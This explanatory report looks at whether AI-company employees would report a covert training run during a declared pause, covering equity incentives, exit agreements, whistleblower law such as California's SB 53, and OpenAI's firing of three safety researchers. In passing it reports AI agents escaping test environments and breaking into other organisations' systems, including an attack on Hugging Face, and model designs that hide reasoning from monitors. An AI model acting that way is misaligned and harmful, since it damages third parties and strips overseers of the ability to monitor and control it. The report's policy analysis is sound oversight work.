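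Both companies filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in 2026 (The Business Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). A listing would eventually let staff sell their shares whenever they liked. But in the months before it, a scandal could postpone the listing or lower the share price just when employees expect to become wealthy. Silence from Anthropic's staff during this winter's delay is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the pause is being kept than silence a year after a listing would be.

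Tender offers can also make people freer to speak. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion. An engineer who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose a job. The employees with the most to fear are probably recent hires, whose wealth is almost all in unvested or unsold shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

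Until 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, and departing employees who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Business Insider reports that the language had been standard since 2019 and that some people had seven days to sign. OpenAI resisted when at least two of them asked for more time.

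Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress, refused. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald. TIME reported about $2 million.

Within days of Piper's report, OpenAI promised to drop the clause from its standard papers and release former employees from it. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner. Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo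 (researcher)*.

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise safety concerns and support open criticism. OpenAI replied that it already had channels for concerns, including an anonymous hotline. But Kokotajlo said that several current OpenAI employees had signed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation.

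For about five years, an outsider who was reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former staff would have been misled. The people who had signed could not even explain their silence. A similar clause would badly damage a pause, because it would silence people who have just left, who know recent secrets and no longer have a job to protect.

OpenAI now says that departing employees keep their vested equity whether or not they sign anything. It released former staff from non-disparagement agreements that bound only the employee, so anyone whose agreement also bound OpenAI may still be bound. Employees who lose their jobs can still lose their unvested equity. Employees also still have a duty of confidentiality, which OpenAI cited when it dismissed the three safety researchers. An engineer who wanted to reveal a covert run would probably worry more about that duty than about a ban on criticism.

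### What research on corporate fraud shows

Economists have studied similar choices at companies that misled investors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They selected these from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits by removing small firms and weak cases, then read about 800 news articles on each alleged fraud to find out who first brought it to light.

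Employees had exposed the fraud in 17 per cent of the cases, more often than the media (13 per cent), auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator (7 per cent). Dyck and colleagues counted only whoever started the exposure, so they credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press called an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower. Staff who confirm what others have found may be more common than the 17 per cent suggests.

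But people other than staff exposed five out of six of these frauds, and they had published accounts and share prices to work from. Outsiders have much less to examine during a training pause.

Among the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their duties for reporting. In 45 per cent of the employee cases, the person stayed anonymous. These figures cover only people who decided that reporting was worth the risk, and those who expected worse treatment may have kept quiet.

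In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and it becomes worthless if the market price stays below that price. Posner (2016) describes their sample as 784 shareholder class actions, and Fortune (2017) describes it as 663 firms alleged to have misreported between 1996 and 2011.

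Misreporting firms granted ordinary staff more stock options during the misreporting than in other years, and more than comparable firms did. These grants averaged 2.44 per cent of the firm's shares where no employee blew the whistle, compared with 1.37 per cent where one did.

This fits the idea that equity keeps employees silent, but doesn't prove it. In a published reply, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial". Firms that grant many options may differ in other ways, such as growing faster and having happier staff who trust their managers. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* also sets out an argument that equity should encourage reporting. Shareholders do better in the long run if someone stops a fraud early, so an employee who expects to hold shares for years has a reason to speak.

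AI staff, who often have far more equity than the employees in these studies, are probably also reluctant to damage their own wealth, though the size of the effect may differ. False accounts directly inflate a share price, and Dyck and colleagues found that prices fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around an exposure. Exposing a broken pause might not have the same effect, because investors might punish the company for lying or might be pleased that it had a better model than they thought. Breaking a voluntary pause may also be legal, unlike fraud, so an AI employee would have less reason to fear punishment for keeping quiet.

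An internal hotline reduces some of the risk of reporting, but the report goes to the company that broke the pause. Retaliation can be hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that a disputed dismissal sends a message to everyone still at the company, even if nobody can establish why the person was dismissed.

### Loyalty, rivals and honest doubt

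Some employees would stay silent even if reporting did them no harm. Someone who trusts the company's leaders may assume they had a good reason for a training run or had checked with lawyers. Kokotajlo seems to have lost this trust slowly. In 2023, he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo stayed for some months more.

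People who lose trust often leave without reporting anything specific. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, about 16 of roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI remained at OpenAI. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". Outsiders can infer from such departures that something worries the staff, but not what it is. Coxon, for example, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it might in future. Resignations can also make a later breach easier to hide, because the colleagues who stay are likely to be more loyal on average.

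Staff who fear a rival can come to see a breach as self-defence. Coxon described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. An Anthropic engineer who believed that OpenAI was secretly training might think it irresponsible to expose a covert run at Anthropic. Good evidence that one developer was keeping its pause could therefore make staff at another more willing to report a breach.

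Foreign staff may stay silent because losing their job could force them to leave the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave. A well-known researcher could probably find a sponsor in time, but a junior engineer with a family might not want to risk it.

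Doubt about the facts may keep more people silent than any of these reasons. Kokotajlo's account of a possible breach shows how hard it can be to be sure. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, without approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. An employee who heard second-hand about a forbidden training run would likewise be risking their career on a claim about which model was on which chips, and the company could deny it.

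### Reasons to speak

Employees who want AI development to slow down may still not report a broken pause. In late July 2026, a petition for some way to slow AI development drew more than 1,000 signatures from staff at the big AI companies, whereas only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter. The petition's signatories would presumably take a breach seriously, but asking for a policy alongside a thousand colleagues is much safer than accusing one's own employer. A developer could also keep known signatories away from a covert training run.

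Staff also talk anonymously to the press. When Altman told a company-wide meeting in September that OpenAI might slow its development, several people described the discussion to Bloomberg even though the details were private. Each could expect to be hard to identify because so many people were at the meeting. The dozen or so people who understood a small covert run would lack that protection.

AI researchers can usually find other work, so the threat of dismissal is less frightening than in most industries. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only months before he resigned, and Ho's company was already attracting heavy interest when it was a day old. But neither had revealed a company secret. A rival with its own secrets might hesitate to hire someone who had, and there are few possible employers at the frontier.

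### Whether a reward would be enough

Money can also encourage people to report. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, and the gap remained after they controlled for other differences between industries. The successful claimants received $46.7 million on average. An earlier version of the study (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that rewards helped to uncover fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits, although Rotblat had feared that payment would attract false reports.

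The SEC runs a similar programme for breaches of securities law. It pays people who volunteer original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. In the year to September 2026, it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The previous year, it awarded about $60 million to 48 people.

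A typical informant still has a poor chance of being paid. The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the latest year, or 400 for every award, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). That ratio exaggerates the difficulty because many tips are worthless. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025. But even useful information may earn nothing. The same report describes an informant who substantially advanced an investigation and received no money because the SEC had not collected any. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in those three months.

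Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones. If the share price fell by 20 per cent after they reported a breach and they lost their job, they would lose about $1.4 million, as well as any salary. A 10 per cent award would cover this only if the SEC collected $14 million, and a 30 per cent award only if it collected about $4.7 million. If the engineer saw a one-in-ten chance of receiving an award, the SEC would have to collect $140 million or $47 million for the expected award to cover the loss. In the latest year, the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion across all its cases.

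The breach would also have to involve securities law. A lie in Anthropic's prospectus about when pretraining had stopped might qualify, because investors rely on it, but a lie in a blog post would be a less obvious case. The SEC can also reduce an award if the informant took part in the misconduct or profited from it, as it did four times in 2025. The engineers who ran the forbidden training would know the most about it and might face that reduction. The SEC cut another eight awards that year because people had waited too long to report, though a similar rule would be useful during a pause that lasts only weeks.

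Rewards may help even when nobody claims one, because managers who expect to be reported are less likely to cheat. Chicago Booth describes research on American states that passed laws rewarding people who exposed financial fraud against the state. Companies covered by the laws became less likely to show signs of accounting fraud, and their auditors' fees tended to fall by 5 per cent.

A reward for reporting breaches of a training pause would need a source of money other than fines, since a company that breaks a voluntary promise may never pay one. Developers could pay into a fund in advance, and an independent body could use it to pay a set sum for each report it confirmed, modeled on Szilard's fixed award of a million dollars. For many senior staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, however, a million dollars would no longer cover what they stood to lose.

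## Which laws protect a person who reports a broken pause?

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the law protects employees who tell the state about a broken pause if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law. Breaking a public promise isn't always illegal, so the protection depends on where the company made the promise and what it has said since. A smaller group of safety staff is also protected when reporting a grave danger, even if the company has broken no law. Neither protection clearly covers an employee who goes to a journalist.

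California has two relevant laws. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, the general whistleblower law, covers employees in every industry. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals only with the most advanced AI models. It sets safety duties for developers and adds special protection for some of their staff (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later reinforcement learning (RL), so the law covers an RL run forbidden by the pause as well as pretraining. Many of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research organisation.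 Anthropic's revenue is now far above $500 million, so it probably meets both conditions too.

### What employees can report, and to whom

Under the general law, an employee can report a legal violation to a government agency, the police, or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate it. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation. This standard is fairly generous, because an employee can meet it and still be wrong. An engineer who had seen a forbidden model's weights changing would probably meet it, but one who had only heard a rumour might not.

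SB 53 gives extra protection to "covered employees", the staff whose job is to judge or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, and loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. These employees can report a violation of SB 53's safety duties. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened.

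The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

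It is unclear how many people are covered employees. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since weight theft is one of the listed incidents. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may eventually have to decide, but until then many employees will have to report without knowing whether they have the extra protection.

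SB 53 lets covered employees report certain dangers and violations to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. Developers can't forbid these reports by contract. OpenAI cited a duty of confidentiality when it dismissed three safety researchers, but that duty could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making such a report to the Attorney General.

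SB 53's list of recipients leaves out journalists and the outside assessors whom developers have begun to admit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will let four organisations talk to the researchers and engineers whose work they examine. SB 53 would not clearly protect an engineer who mentioned a covert training run in one of those discussions.

### The internal channel and the remedies

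Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. LawAI thinks that other employees can most likely use the same channel to report a violation of the law. Every month, the company must tell the person who reported how its investigation is going and what it has done. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with an officer or director accused in the report.

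These deadlines are long for a short pause. During a six-week pause, the reporter might receive only one update, and the directors might not learn of the report until the pause had ended. The rule about accused officers is sensible, but it helps only if the reporter knows whom to accuse. An engineer who found a covert run might not know which executive had approved it.

SB 53 requires only good faith for covered employees to make an internal report, but it protects them against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the internal channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished them.

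The remedies for retaliation are stronger than the reporting channel. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

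LawAI puts the state's own penalty at no more than $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's safety duties. An engineer with $3 million in shares would care much more about the court order. If it restored their job, their unvested shares might continue to vest, though the order would not protect them from a fall in the share price after the report.

### Is breaking a voluntary pause illegal?

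Suppose a pretraining engineer at a large California developer sees a training run that the company's public pause forbids. The engineer writes training code and has no safety duties, so they are probably not a covered employee. They would have to rely on the general law, which would require reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law.

The engineer is in the best position if the company wrote the pause into its frontier AI framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow this document, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. If the framework bans the run, starting it violates state law, and the engineer can report it to the Attorney General.

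The company could still change the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company might therefore argue that it removed the pause just before the run began and had 30 days to disclose the change, which is most of a six-week pause. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust its pause could close this gap by promising in the framework to publish any change before acting on it.

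If a company announced its pause only in a blog post, a training run that breaks the pause might not be illegal, but the company's statements about the run could be. California bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their framework.

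Timing would then matter a lot. Suppose the company announced the pause on 1 November and secretly started training on the 20th. If it had planned the run all along, the announcement was false. If it changed its mind on the 19th, the announcement was honest, but a statement on the 25th that the pause was holding would be false. If it said nothing more after the announcement, the engineer would have the harder task of arguing that leaving the announcement online misled people.

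The false statement would also have to concern catastrophic risk. OpenAI's pauses fit reasonably well, because the company announced them after its models had escaped from closed environments, and SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks among its dangers. A pause to save money would not fit. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which could help a chief executive whose subordinates had hidden the run.

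California's unfair competition law might provide another basis for a report. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a false claim about a pause could be one if it was likely to deceive the public. No court appears to have applied the law to a training pause.

The legal force of a company's promise to a government depends on its form. OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the accord among that month's voluntary measures. Breaking a voluntary promise would not by itself be a legal violation that the engineer could report. A contract would bind the company, but breaching it wouldn't necessarily break a statute. Lying to federal officials about a matter within their authority is a crime, however, so the engineer could report the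 company if it had falsely assured an agency that no training run had taken place.

A court order would give the engineer a much firmer basis for reporting a broken pause. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge ordered a halt and the company secretly continued, it would be defying the court.

The engineer would have less legal protection if the government wanted the training run. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A classified project could therefore fall outside much of the law.

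### If the reporter is a safety researcher or a contractor

A safety researcher who is a covered employee could report everything the engineer could, and also a danger. For example, the forbidden run might involve a model that had already escaped from a test environment and attacked other companies. The researcher might then reasonably believe that training it further posed a catastrophic risk, even if the company had promised the pause only in a blog post. But breaking a promise to pause doesn't by itself make a run dangerous, and covert training of a fairly ordinary model might fall far below SB 53's threshold.

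The Attorney General might also be unable to do much about a danger that breaks no law. LawAI finds that the office has no clear mandate to intervene and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The researcher would be safer from retaliation, but the training run could continue.

A contractor has much less protection, because both California laws cover only employees. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower section before passing it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. The general law might protect a technician on a cloud company's payroll from that company, since it is their employer.

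The exclusion matters because suppliers may employ many of the 80 or so people who would keep the cluster working during a covert pretraining run.

The table shows how the example changes if each person reports to the Attorney General.

| Where the company promised the pause | Pretraining engineer | Safety researcher who is a covered employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its published safety framework | The general law applies, because the run violates SB 53 | Both laws apply | Probably no protection |
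| A blog post | The general law applies if the company's statements were illegal | The same, and SB 53 also applies if the run poses a catastrophic danger | Probably no protection |
| A promise to a government | The general law applies if the company broke a law or court order, or lied to officials | The same, and SB 53 also applies if the run poses a catastrophic danger | Probably no protection |

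### Has anyone used SB 53?

No court ruling or penalty under SB 53 appears to be public yet. Employees may have made reports, but outsiders could not easily find out because the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of these reports, containing only anonymised and combined information.

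An engineer could therefore report a covert run in the second week of a pause without the public hearing about it. The Attorney General can pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but has no duty to tell the public. This is another reason to be careful about treating public silence as evidence that the pause is being kept. The Attorney General's office, unlike the public, would at least know whether anyone had contacted it.

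The first big test of SB 53's incident rules was discouraging. The state said the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing the narrower law instead.

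California did sue OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, but mainly under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition law and public nuisance law in its heading. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a claim under each. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, let its agents break into other organisations' systems, and endangered the public through this testing.

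California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, so it does not appear to be suing for SB 53 penalties. A breach of SB 53 could still support its case, as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law. California also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were in the company's published framework.

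OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

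The case could still help someone who reports a broken pause. If the court accepts that misleading statements about safety are unfair competition, a false claim about a pause might be too. The engineer in the blog-post example would then have a better reason to believe that the company had broken the law.

The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office. A state might need employees as witnesses to help settle such a dispute, and California law protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation.

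In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four private organisations also ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The organisations could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Critics mostly object that SB 53 protects too few people and covers too few dangers. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes an advocate who had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" provisions. She complained that the final version covered only certain staff and certain catastrophic threats. LawAI notes that a danger likely to kill 49 people would apparently not qualify. A risk of hundreds of deaths might not either, if the deaths happened in separate incidents.

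The law's limits partly reflect political compromise. The California Assembly analysis lists other changes to the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the new exemption for good-faith statements. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported the bill. San Francisco Public Press reports that other safety organisations, some funded by AI companies, worry that too much mandatory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage.

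There is also a case for giving special protection to a limited group. LawAI argues that the employees responsible for handling critical incidents are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports are likely to be better informed. It also credits SB 53 with giving employees their first way to correct a company's false statements about its safety framework, though only by reporting them to the authorities.

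The narrow definition of a covered employee matters less for a training pause if the company puts the pause in its framework, because any employee can then report a breach under the general law. The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend. A technician can have good evidence about a cluster without being able to judge catastrophic risk, and California could protect their report without requiring that judgment.

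### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. As LawAI explains, it covers contractors and lets people report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without identifying a legal violation. Significant danger to even one person can be enough. A contractor who worked on a secret training run in New York could therefore have protection that a contractor in San Francisco would lack.

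New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers safety duties similar to SB 53's but appears to leave the protection of staff to the general law. The new duties should still help employees, because reporting a breach of them means reporting a violation of law.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The state's general Whistleblower Act, which legislators broadened with effect from 2025, protects employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Which state's law applies usually depends on where the person works, so an engineer can't just choose the most helpful one.

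The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, which member countries carry out through their own laws, covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law, and it also protects their relatives from retaliation. LawAI thinks California's lack of similar protection for relatives could discourage reports, because many AI workers in the San Francisco area have partners who also work in AI.

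The directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, has an online channel for anonymous reports. Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities have not acted in time or the public faces imminent danger.

But the AI Act does not require a developer to keep a voluntary pause. To be protected, a European employee would need to report some other breach, such as the company giving false information to the AI Office. An engineer in San Francisco could also send the office a tip, but probably couldn't use European law to get their job back.

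### The federal bill

No federal law deals specifically with whistleblowers at AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold much better suited to uncertain AI risks than SB 53's. The bill would also ban agreements that commit employees in advance to settling disputes under the act in private arbitration.

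Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger. This could help the pretraining engineer in the blog-post example, who would not need to be on a safety team or show that the company had broken its framework. The engineer would still need to connect the forbidden run to a real danger.

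According to Legal 500, the bill would protect independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, however, describe this protection as an improvement in a later version, which Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November.

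Democrats then won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters have to pass this one within weeks, perhaps as part of the defence bill, or introduce it again. The new majority might welcome it, but incoming committee leaders have also promised to investigate chip exports, data centres and much else, so AI whistleblowers will have to compete for their attention.

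### Could Congress override the state laws?

Congress could also remove some of the state duties that make a broken pause reportable. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt, or override, state laws on how developers build AI models. The largest developers would instead have to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

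Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The effect on employees would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress removed SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, breaking a pause set out in that framework might no longer violate California law. But California's general whistleblower law also covers violations of federal law, so employees could probably still report a breach under that law if the new federal rules included a similar duty. The special protection for covered employees who report a danger would be at greater risk, though Sayidali and colleagues note that the Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower protections.

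Suits like California's case against OpenAI would be more likely to survive. Saxena explains that the draft leaves general consumer protection laws in place, and California's unfair competition law is probably one of them. A false public statement about a pause could therefore still be illegal even if SB 53 no longer applied.

The threat to state laws has eased since the election. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. California could then keep any stricter duties in SB 53, and employees there could continue to report developers that broke them.

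## What has happened to AI staff who took concerns outside in 2026?

No insider appears to have publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking a declared pause in 2026. Staff raised other concerns that year, but the results would not encourage someone who had discovered a covert training run to report it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating their contacts with an outsider. Its executives had earlier dismissed a warning from two employees, months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic reached a huge audience, but he described no specific breach that anyone could check.

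### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

Two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The paper urged developers to preserve these notes, which people can read to see what a model is planning. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, co-authored the paper and managed programmes on OpenAI's safety team.

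By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would leave less of a model's reasoning in writing. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal in August and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He told the Wall Street Journal, in the report reprinted by Hindustan Times, that he also shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

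Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak had an official reason to talk to him. They used OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The scope of the inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI. Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. In a letter to the company published on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal cited new reporting that OpenAI may have limited the audit (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

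On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

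A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

### Two accounts of the reasons

OpenAI first said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had mentioned, and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it. It said that Signal was not an approved tool, but that using it was not the only reason for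 the dismissals.

The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not which messages it meant. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

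The three replied on 8 October with a four-page open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of the Astra article, and said that they had acted within their roles and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations.

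Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said all three researchers were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Some evidence supports OpenAI's denial. The researchers had openly criticised the company or its industry while they worked there, so OpenAI could have acted sooner if it had wanted to punish criticism. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In another post, Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 per cent.

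But the company's public explanation doesn't match the one Korbak says he heard in private. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Critics also noted that the company had signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent evaluators, two days earlier. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. OpenAI says, however, that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside group.

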